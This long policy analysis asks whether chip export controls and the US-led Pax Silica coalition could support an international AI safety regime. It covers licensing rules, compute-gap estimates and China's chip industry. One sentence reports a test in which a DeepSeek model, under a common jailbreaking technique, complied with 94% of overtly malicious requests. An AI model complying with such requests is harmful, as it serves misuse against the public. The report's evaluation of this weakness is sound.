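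Chip controls are no evidence that members would obey safety rules. The relevant evidence is what members' laws require and what their companies do, and most of the restraints on American developers are still voluntary. A club could succeed completely in keeping chips from China and still waste the lead this gave it because its own members did not follow safety rules.

The best evidence on whether members stay together comes from history and from exporters' finances. The United States and its allies maintained CoCom, their Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc, for more than four decades, though they quarrelled over it. Today, Dutch, Japanese and South Korean firms lose Chinese customers because of rules that Washington designed. Third countries also matter because chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. The groups that control nuclear, missile and chemical exports have long dealt with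 suppliers that are not members. Belfield expects large importers such as the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia to resent limits on their access.

A cap on training needs all five premises, but common tests require only that members obey the rules and stay together, which they can do without any power over chips. The premises can also conflict, because stricter denial costs members more in lost sales and gives outsiders more reason to find other suppliers.

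### Pax Silica, the club that exists

The United States has already formed a club around the AI supply chain, called Pax Silica. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, lists seven states that signed the founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. India followed in February 2026. By late June the group had 24 members, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*. The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU that month, citing secure supply chains and European competitiveness (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). Counts differ slightly, with ITIF giving 25 signatories in August and Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* giving 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan.

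A safety club's most important members are those that host the chokepoints. The Netherlands, home of the lithography firm ASML, at first took part in Pax Silica without signing, despite American overtures, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. By June, The National listed it as a member. The Atlantic Council also described Taiwan as a partner that had not signed. On paper, most of the places that Belfield's agreement would need are already in Pax Silica or work with it.

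#### What the signatories agreed to

The declaration is about supply chains. Its signatories want to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, invest together in everything from minerals to data centres, and protect sensitive technology. They describe trustworthy AI systems as essential to their security but promise no tests, incident reports or limits on training.

The Pax Silica declaration exists in at least two versions, and the later one is milder. In the December 2025 version, which NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reprinted, signatories referred to "coordinating the enforcement" of their policies to keep sensitive technology from "countries or entities of concern". The later version, which Lithuania's government posted, mentions only cooperation on enforcement and leaves out the countries of concern. It also changes "coercive dependencies"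 to "excessive dependencies" and drops a reference to the policies of "third countries". Neither version names China. The changes probably made signing easier for states that trade heavily with China, but they also weakened the part of the declaration closest to a supplier regime, in which states agree not to sell a technology to certain buyers.

In June 2026, 35 countries and regions signed a separate statement on AI policy, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, which Japan's foreign ministry has published. The signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation" and aim to champion "a pro-growth regulatory environment". They also hope to export AI technology jointly and to promote both open and closed models. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarised the statement as a commitment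 to "pro-growth policies over strict regulations", but the actual wording is looser and doesn't forbid strict regulation. A government could argue that safety tests promote innovation by making people more willing to use AI, though it would have to make that case to Washington.

Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, has been blunter than either text. He told the June meeting that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". At an earlier event covered by New India Abroad, he said the United States believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and would resist burdensome regulations that reached across borders. He also presented Pax Silica as a way to shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to Brussels Report (2026).

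Ten members went further in San Francisco on 15 November 2026. In their declaration, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), they define the "sensitive technologies" they want to protect as goods, software and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft would give hostile actors a military advantage, or whose misuse could pose serious risks to members' security. They also plan five working groups, including one on the "security and resilience" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. According to a footnote, some participants simply mean artificial intelligence by the term. An article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), called the group an "exclusive small circle".

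#### Whether it could carry safety rules

Pax Silica has the right members for a safety club, but so far it offers no benefit that they would fear losing and requires no safety commitments in return. Members can share investment opportunities and get help with buying American AI products. Helberg has also announced a "Pax Pass", which would speed their high-value AI goods through Panama. These advantages are real, but a government is unlikely to accept inspections of its data centres in exchange for them.

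Advanced chips would be a much stronger incentive, but members' access to them is uncertain. Members promise only to "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology. Konark Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, notes that this offer came without licensing requirements, unlike the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. According to the Atlantic Council, India, the UAE and Singapore all resented being in that tier. A safety club would have to bring conditions back, and some of the same governments would object. They might object less to conditions based on a country's safety practice than to a ranking drawn up in Washington, because they could meet such conditions by their own efforts.

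Washington has also shown that it will withhold AI from members. In June, The National reported that the US Department of Commerce had forced Anthropic to disable access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national". The order made no exception for citizens of Pax Silica countries. A State Department representative said that protecting technology did not conflict with the coalition's purpose. But a club can't use access to frontier models to reward good conduct if its members lose that access along with everyone else. Bhandari had warned in March that India would want assurances against arbitrary withdrawal.

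The only condition American officials have considered enforcing is loyalty. The Jerusalem Post reported on a draft State Department letter, seen by Reuters in August, that told signatories they could not combine Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives". The draft didn't name China, but an American official told Reuters that countries could not "have it both ways" between the two blocs. Reuters could not establish when or in what form the letter would go out. The letter would have done the opposite of Belfield's agreement, which would give chips to a country with Chinese ties and good safeguards but refuse them to a loyal ally with bad safeguards.

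Minimum security standards for model weights would fit Pax Silica better than any other task a safety regime might take on. Weights arguably fall under the San Francisco definition already, because they are software whose theft could give a hostile state a military advantage. American companies would also gain from common protection against theft. Tests for dangerous capabilities could follow, since the definition also mentions misuse. The Atlantic Council argues that the group needs common standards anyway, because American AI products have to satisfy regulators in other markets, and that the group could become the basis of a shared regulatory zone. The EU's accession shows that members can have their own strict AI laws. A cap on training would go against nearly everything Helberg has said the group is for.

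Even securing model weights would need more than the San Francisco signatories. The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) lists the nine countries that joined the United States: Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. The Netherlands, Taiwan and the EU were not among them. The ten signatories could write security standards for their own data centres, but they would need the agreement of the Dutch and Taiwanese governments to withhold lithography machines or the most advanced logic chips from a country that ignored those standards.

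## Control of chips and chipmaking equipment, and the lead it buys

The United States already withholds from China much of what Belfield's agreement would withhold, but it does so under its own export law and without safety conditions. The case for a club assumes that its members control an input outsiders need and can deny it to them for long enough to matter. The US export controls are the best available test of both assumptions.

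### What the controls withhold

The most direct control is a limit on finished chips. In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which had come out in 2020, as Chris McGuire explains in *China's AI Chip Deficit*. McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, wants the controls to stay.

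A country that can't buy AI chips can try to make them, so other controls cover what a chip factory needs. The United States has restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) since December 2024. McGuire cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do a chip's arithmetic) in 2025 but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips, because it was short of HBM. Even with two dies in every chip, the shortage would have cut Huawei's output by more than half.

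The oldest of these restrictions is on lithography machines. SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, reportedly ordered an EUV machine in April 2018, but the first Trump administration blocked such sales, according to Allen's testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. SMIC still has no EUV machine, so it uses DUV machines and prints the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI expects this to keep SMIC from getting beyond the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process until at least the end of the decade, with about half as many transistors in a given area as TSMC can print. Controls also cover the more advanced DUV machines, but China can still buy older ones.

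Restrictions on servicing affect machines that China already owns. The companies that make chipmaking equipment also install it, repair it and train their customers to use it. Before October 2022 they could do this for advanced Chinese factories, and industry sources told Allen that the companies sometimes also helped develop new manufacturing processes. American firms are still allowed to service Chinese factories that make older kinds of chips. Allen suspects that some Chinese firms have obtained advice for advanced production by deceiving their suppliers. Anthropic wants governments to close the remaining gaps in the rules on DUV machines and their maintenance.

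### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

A Chinese company could avoid all these limits by designing a chip and paying a foreign factory to make it. In 2019 Huawei launched an AI chip that it had designed and TSMC had made on a 7-nanometre process, a year before Nvidia sold its first chip of that generation. The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic performance of an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Huawei has gone from ahead of Nvidia to four years behind, though other things also changed in those years.

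The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign chipmakers from filling Chinese orders for AI chips. Export law normally covers goods that leave a country's territory, but this rule extends American law to certain goods that foreign companies make with American software, technology or equipment. For example, TSMC, a Taiwanese company, needs an American licence to deliver an AI chip to a Chinese firm, even if the chip never enters the United States, because the chip's designers used American software and TSMC's factory uses American machines.

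The rule covers advanced computing chips bound for any destination, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the latest revision keeps this scope. Factories must also presume that any advanced logic chip from a designer without American approval is a controlled AI chip, unless they can show otherwise. These precautions can fail. McGuire writes that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024.

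### From the first ban to the H200

The rules have changed often since 2022, and the changes have not always made them stricter. The table draws mainly on the chronology in Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. The H20 dates come from Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans the best AI chips and restricts chipmaking technology |
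| October 2023 | Covers chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits, and sales to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM |
| January 2025 | Issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would require licences worldwide |
| April 2025 | Halts sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for China |
| May 2025 | Announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
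| July 2025 | Allows H20 sales again |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of the H200 |
| January 2026 | Begins reviewing H200 applications case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, and formally withdraws the AI Diffusion Rule |

The H200 decision was the largest loosening of the export controls. The chip has over six times the processing power of the H20, the best that Nvidia could previously sell to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, had presumed it would refuse to license such sales. In January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review.

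An exporter must certify that American customers have enough chips, that production for China won't use factory capacity those customers need, and that the buyer has adequate security procedures. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* reports that sales to China may not exceed half the quantity shipped to American customers for domestic use, and that the chips carry a 25% tariff as they pass through the United States.

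Exporters sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000 between December 2025 and May 2026, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, three companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed firms.

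Far fewer chips seem to have arrived. In July a senior Commerce official told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in Chinese sales of the H200 and related chips for the quarter to 25 October, but said in November that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a public reason. Beijing has also restricted imports, and Financial Express, citing Reuters, says around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

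### The position in December 2026

Chips more powerful than the H200 still can't be sold to China. The H200 can be sold there with a licence, but Nvidia isn't shipping it. Advanced chips for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also require a licence. BIS confirmed this in May, after its handling of the AI Diffusion Rule had left exporters unsure, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

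The newest restrictions took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a social media user sees, are exempt. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

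The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so roughly 750 of them reach the threshold. A cluster that small would need more than four years at full speed to perform the 10²⁶ operations of a very large training run in 2025.

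The legal basis for this rule is contestable. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had previously advised that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over such services, apparently because it thought it needed the legislation.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, though it exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements. BIS announced this on 15 November, the day Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration, so membership of Pax Silica doesn't guarantee access to chips. The Commerce Department says it may impose import restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion. Such restrictions would resemble Nordhaus's tariff, but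 they would punish a country for helping China evade the controls rather than for neglecting safety.

BIS gave up a more useful precedent for a safety club when it withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule was meant to give the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips to companies and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. The withdrawal also ended the rule's export control on some model weights. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

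A September 2025 rule would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. Congress may tighten other controls before then. Reuters reports that the annual defence bill may include the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to verify where their AI chips are.

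### How large the compute gap is

The most widely quoted estimate, from McGuire's study, is that Huawei will produce 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The study multiplies the number of chips each company makes by their rated performance. Anthropic cites the figures without mentioning that they rest on assumptions very favourable to Huawei. McGuire assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, twice the highest public estimate, then two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Elsewhere in the study, he puts the favourable case for 2026 at about 5%.

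Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei did make 800,000 chips in 2025, which suggests that the favourable case was closer to the truth. It expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia to make 5.9 million. Since Nvidia's chips are also several times faster, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's output at 23 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total processing power) and Huawei's at 880,000. Huawei's share is just under 4%, or 6% at the upper end of the uncertainty range. McGuire seems to have underestimated Huawei's production but got the ratio about right.

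Huawei's share may fall before it rises. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory in 2026. Chinese-made memory alone would then support production equal to only about 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. Because Huawei had time to stock up, a control that began in December 2024 is only now taking full effect.

The H200 decision mattered because the 879,000 approved chips, each with about the same processing power as an H100, would have given China roughly as much new computing power as Huawei's entire output for 2026. McGuire calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029, and exporters applied to ship more than three million.

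Comparing Huawei with Nvidia doesn't measure the gap between China and the United States, because Nvidia sells worldwide, Google and Amazon make their own chips, and Chinese developers use many foreign chips. In Epoch AI's count of compute installed since 2022, the American share is about seven times the Chinese one, a much smaller ratio than the 26 to 1 in this year's output. Anthropic also cites a study that estimates an American advantage of about 11 times if Washington tightens its restrictions. Anthropic doesn't explain how the study reached this number and would gain commercially from tighter restrictions, so the estimate deserves less weight than the two for Huawei, whose assumptions are public.

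### From compute to time

A safety regime needs to know how much time a compute advantage buys. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose they reduce it by a factor of g each year, and a rival has 1/R of the compute behind today's best model. The rival can match that model once algorithms have improved by a factor of R, which takes t years, where gᵗ = R. Therefore

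t = ln R / ln g.

If the compute requirement falls threefold each year, a rival with a ninth of the compute needs two years to meet it. Nobody knows g precisely, so the table covers a wide range of values for g and four values of R.

| R | Where the ratio comes from | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Compute installed in the United States and China since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 1.8 years | 1.1 years | 6 months |
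| 11 | American advantage under tighter restrictions (study cited by Anthropic) | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 7 months |
| 26 | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2026 (Epoch AI) | 3.0 years | 1.8 years | 10 months |
| 50 | Output of Nvidia and Huawei in 2027 (McGuire's favourable case for Huawei) | 3.6 years | 2.2 years | 11 months |

The formula assumes that a model's ability depends only on compute and algorithms, leaving out data and talent. It also assumes that two countries' largest training runs differ by the same ratio as their total compute, although a country with fewer chips can concentrate them on one model. Finally, it assumes that both sides have the same algorithms. Anthropic argues that a shortage of compute also slows algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to run experiments. If so, the times in the table would be longer. They would be shorter if a follower improved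 faster than g, which might happen if it learned from the leader's published or copied work.

The assumption that matters most is that the rival's compute stands still. If it grows by a factor of h each year, the time falls to

t = ln R / ln(gh).

McGuire reports that the compute used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. If the rival's compute grows at the same rate and R = 11, the rival needs 11 months instead of 2.2 years at g = 3, and nine months at g = 6.

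### Why the measured gap is only months

An 11-fold advantage in compute is therefore compatible with a fairly small lead in models. The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds the same amount of time. If g = 3 and both sides' compute grows 4.2-fold a year, each doubling adds a little over three months, and an increase in the ratio from 7 to 11 adds only about two months.

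On the same assumptions, the sevenfold ratio in installed compute implies a lead of about nine months, compared with a measured lead of six and a half to eight months. The inputs are too rough for a difference of one or two months to mean much, but distillation, smuggled chips, rented computing and the freedom to concentrate chips on a few models probably explain part of it.

The controls have some effect even though the lead is small, and without them Chinese developers might not be behind at all. Allen quotes Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

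The formula can also be used to check Anthropic's claim that tighter chip controls and an end to copying could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. With g = 3 and growth of 4.2, a 12-month lead requires an advantage of about 13 times, close to the 11 that Anthropic cites. A 24-month lead requires about 160 times. If China's compute stopped growing, the US lead would increase by almost seven months each year, going from 11 months to 24 in about two years. But a standstill is unlikely while Huawei adds hundreds of thousands of chips a year. On these numbers, the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible, and the upper end would require China's compute growth to slow drastically.

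### What denial can do for safety

Denial can provide time for a slowdown or for fixing software, though this helps only if people use the time well. It can also give governments some say over who trains large models. The November rule requires exporters, chip factories and data centres to investigate their customers, including who ultimately owns them. Regulators could use the same checks to find large training runs by anyone, though the rule currently targets companies from China and other embargoed countries. A fixed threshold will become less useful as algorithms improve. Today, 750 H100s would need four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. In two years, the same chips could match the result in under six months if g is 3, or in about six weeks if g is 6.

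But denying China chips can't make its models safe. Anthropic cites a CAISI test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American reference models. DeepSeek released that model after more than two years of chip controls, and the controls did nothing to improve its safeguards. Having plenty of chips doesn't make American models safe either, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

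A government can also trade the controls for something it wants. The United States suspended its Affiliates Rule in return for China suspending limits on rare-earth exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). So far Washington has used this leverage to get minerals and tariff revenue. BIS already asks buyers of H200s to prove that their security procedures are adequate, so a licence could also require them to test any large model they train on the chips and share the results. Whether Chinese companies would accept such a condition depends on how badly they need the chips and whether Beijing allows the imports.

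## Whether exclusion speeds up China's own chip industry

A condition on a chip licence works only while the buyer needs the chips. Critics of export controls argue that withholding chips ends this need. Chinese companies that can't buy the best foreign chips and machines have to buy Chinese ones, which gives domestic suppliers customers and revenue they couldn't have won in open competition. The critics expect these suppliers to use the money to improve until China can do without foreign supplies. Threatening to withhold those supplies would then have no effect, and the world would have a second chip supply chain that no club could govern.

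This objection makes three claims: export controls drive China's effort to build its own chip industry, the effort will succeed soon enough to matter, and a safety regime will then lose something it needs. One can be true without the others. For example, China might build a first-rate chip industry by 2035 for reasons that have little to do with export controls.

### What the controls caused

China was trying to build its own chip industry well before the October 2022 controls. In 2014 it set up a national fund to invest in chip companies. In 2015 it launched Made in China 2025, a ten-year plan to move from cheap goods to high-tech industries such as semiconductors and electric vehicles (Kwang and Lee, *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*). A 2024 review by the research firm Bernstein, which Allen cites, found that China would probably beat the plan's targets for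 designing and making chips but might miss those for equipment and materials. Allen concludes that a product's complexity predicts China's progress better than American controls do. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the machines that make them, without any American export controls.

American pressure made China try harder to build its own chip industry. In April 2018 the United States used export controls against ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, and China's leaders treated this as a turning point. Beijing told local governments to "do everything in their power" to promote the chip sector. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC began replacing its American suppliers, with more than 800 people from the company and its suppliers working on it full time. No significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared they would come and was preparing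 for them. The national chip fund raised more money in 2019 than in 2014, and more again in 2024.

The critics are therefore right that American action made China more determined, but lifting the controls now wouldn't necessarily make it less so, because a government that has seen its companies cut off once will expect it to happen again. Greater determination also doesn't make China more able to succeed. Allen points out that Chinese toolmakers can no longer legally obtain American components or expertise, which makes their work harder.

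#### Beijing's answer to the H20 and the H200

Relaxing American controls does not seem to have ended Chinese chipmakers' protection from competition. Washington allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 again in July 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025), Chinese officials were so angry that they quickly told developers not to buy the chip, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

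The more powerful H200 met similar resistance. In September 2026, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Beijing had avoided the chip to develop its own industry. Nvidia still sold some H200s to China that autumn, but by then Beijing was protecting its chipmakers itself. Industry observers quoted in the state newspaper Global Times called the switch to Chinese chips irreversible, whether Washington tightened or relaxed its controls (Ma Jingjing, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). The newspaper has an interest in making the controls look futile, but if the observers are right, the switch would continue even without exclusion.

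Memory fits the critics' account better. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is preparing to produce HBM3E, a recent generation of high-bandwidth memory. Reuters' sources, cited in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, say only 20% to 30% of its chips are usable, compared with around 70% at the market leader, SK Hynix. CXMT's version should also cost more than foreign HBM3E, and in tests it performed more like the previous generation. Few customers would choose it if they could freely buy from South Korea. CXMT is going ahead because Chinese AI chip designers can't get enough memory elsewhere, and production will give it the practice it needs to improve. The American restriction on HBM probably didn't start the project, since CXMT was already working on HBM3E in 2024 and the restriction came that December, but it did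 give CXMT customers.

### How fast Chinese suppliers are catching up

Announcements of Chinese chip breakthroughs often don't distinguish between laboratory prototypes, test samples and volume production. The distinction matters for a safety regime because a developer can't train a frontier model on a few hundred sample chips.

#### Logic chips

SMIC already makes fairly advanced logic chips in volume. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with its Kirin processors since 2023 (Global Times, *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced*). The Kirin 9030 Pro was the most advanced chip made in China when it came out in late 2025, but the research firm SemiAnalysis judged its performance similar to that of the processor in a three-year-old flagship Android phone. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown which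 found that SMIC was fitting more transistors into the same area but still trailed foreign rivals in efficiency. Huawei now says the next series, the Kirin 9050, is in mass production with 53.5% greater transistor density.

A teardown can't show what share of its chips SMIC has to throw away, and SMIC doesn't publish that figure. Success with phone chips also doesn't carry over directly to AI chips, which are much larger. If defects occur at random and 80% of small chips have none, then only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of chips with six times the area will have none.

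In September 2026, Huawei moved up the launch of its next-generation AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027 and promised yearly upgrades through 2029, according to Ma Tong's *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Global Times, 2026). An earlier launch doesn't guarantee a larger supply. Reuters found that Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, as memory costs made it harder to increase production.

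#### High-bandwidth memory

CXMT had made small quantities of HBM3E for testing by the start of September 2026. Alibaba's chip division and the AI chip designer Cambricon were among those that received it, and they plan to use the memory in commercial products next year if the tests succeed, according to The Tribune's *China's CXMT starts small-scale HBM3E production to supply domestic AI chipmakers*. In late October, one of Reuters' sources expected limited production to begin within two months. CXMT wants to expand capacity in 2027 and has money to do so because it raised about $8.6 billion in a July share listing.

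At current yields, CXMT has to start about three times as many chips as SK Hynix to produce the same number of working ones. People familiar with the company say it is three to five years behind the leaders. SK Hynix and Samsung began selling HBM3E in 2024 and have since moved on to the next generation. Memory is therefore likely to limit Huawei's output for several years, as Epoch AI also expects.

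#### Lithography machines

China has begun producing immersion DUV machines, which put a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer patterns. The machines can make 7-nanometre chips with repeated passes. The state-owned company Aishengna, founded in 2023, planned to build about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*. A source said the machine needed more testing and was far from matching ASML's.

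ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented this as an embarrassment for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had predicted a month earlier that China would make such machines on a commercial scale in the mid-2030s. Five untested machines are not commercial-scale production, so the forecast could still be right, but that looks less likely than it did in June. Even a few reliable machines would be useful to China if the Dutch government stopped ASML from servicing the machines it has already sold there.

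A Chinese EUV machine is much further off. The Tribune's *Experts see political signaling behind China's EUV claims* summarises Reuters' reporting that a team including former ASML engineers completed a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype can generate EUV light but has not produced a working chip. Beijing's target for producing chips is 2028, but people familiar with the project consider 2030 more realistic. Outside experts doubt that China will have a viable machine within a decade.

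In October 2026 the startup Langdao Silex exhibited a separate EUV light source, switched off, and claimed an output of more than 15 watts. Commercial machines need about 500 watts. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that Langdao apparently measured the power where the light is created, while ASML measures it after some has been lost. ASML's early machines had sources of up to 11 watts in 2012, and the company used 250-watt sources in commercial production from 2018. The measurements aren't directly comparable, but at ASML's pace Langdao would have a source ready for commercial production in about 2032. China could go faster because it knows the method works, though it must also master the mirrors and the moving stage that holds the silicon.

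Progress is quicker in other kinds of chipmaking equipment. Bernstein expects Chinese suppliers to hold 52% of their home market in 2028, up from an estimated 28% in 2026, according to Soha's *Trung Quốc công bố "Trái tim" của máy quang khắc EUV*. But a Chinese factory needs every kind of machine, so it could buy most of its equipment at home and still depend on ASML.

On present evidence, China will be short of advanced memory for much of the next three to five years, the period in which Amodei hopes to widen the American lead. It will probably not be mass-producing chips with its own EUV machines during that time. Hardware leverage would be much less reliable for a regime that needed it into the mid-2030s.

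### What a regime would lose

Good Chinese chips would weaken two threats a club could make. One is to withhold chips from China unless it adopts safety rules, and the other is to withhold them from any third country that ignores the rules.

#### The threat against China

The threat against China is already weaker than the shortage of Chinese chips would suggest, because Beijing has shown it will turn down American chips to protect its own industry. But it still wants the restrictions lifted. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University in Shanghai says in the NDTV report that China would like Washington to remove export controls and blacklistings if it wants cooperation on AI. Beijing probably cares most about the restrictions on chipmaking equipment. Ahn Jin-ho, a specialist in EUV at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspects that China publicises its prototypes partly to persuade the United States and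 its allies that those restrictions are pointless.

If China is going to build its own supply chain regardless, access to foreign technology loses value as a bargaining offer each year. A club that intended to trade chips or chipmaking machines for safety commitments would have to make the offer while China still lacked that technology. Waiting would be reasonable only if the club used the restrictions solely to keep its lead.

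A second supply chain would also put chips outside the regime's monitoring. Huawei and SMIC would have no reason to report to a registry like Belfield's, or to fit their chips with location checks and remote switches. The regime could no longer use its own records to estimate the world's total compute, and would find it harder to detect a large training run. Shared safety tests and incident reports would be affected much less.

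#### The threat against third countries

According to NDTV, Huawei has bid to build AI data centres for the Egyptian government, and Washington has hurried to make a counteroffer. Huawei already has customers for its telecoms equipment in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia, according to Phenomenal World. A government that could buy from Huawei would have less reason to accept a club's inspections in return for Nvidia chips.

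Huawei has few chips to spare for now, and each one it exports is one fewer for Chinese developers, who are already paying more because of the shortage. But a small country doesn't need many. One percent of Huawei's estimated output for 2026 has the computing power of about 8,800 Nvidia H100s, nearly 12 times the level at which America's November rule begins to restrict rented data centres. To attempt a training run of 10²⁶ operations in a month, a country would need about 5% of Huawei's output, even if every chip ran at full speed. Huawei could therefore weaken a club's threat to a country that wants ordinary AI services well before it could equip many havens for frontier developers.

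The Chinese government could govern this second chain, a possibility also overlooked by the claim that no club could. Beijing could require Huawei's foreign customers to follow safety rules as a condition of sale, just as Washington could with Nvidia's. A regime would then need the two governments to agree on compatible conditions, which is difficult but still leaves some means of control.

### Where China would be without controls

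Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology policy on President Biden's National Security Council, accepts much of the critics' case. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he sees almost no chance of stopping China from building its own chip industry. He says China usually buys a technology until it can make it, then pushes the foreign supplier out. But he argues that the race would be much tighter if China had the chips as well as the talent and energy. Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, so he has a stake in the debate.

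Allen, who has no such stake, also thinks China would be further ahead without the controls. He considers it possible, perhaps likely, that China would have built the first cluster of a million AI chips, and he thinks its chipmakers might be close to the world's best if they had EUV machines. He also cites Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek, who said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result.

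Critics reply that the controls have produced rivalry without stopping Chinese developers. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) cites DeepSeek's strong models as evidence, and argues that American policy had blocked an international safety regime because no set of rules could be acceptable worldwide without China. It predicted that the pressure on Chinese developers would ease as domestic chips became available, but a shortage of memory has so far prevented this. Washington and Beijing have since agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel with most of the controls still in force, so the controls don't rule out all cooperation, though they may rule out more demanding kinds.

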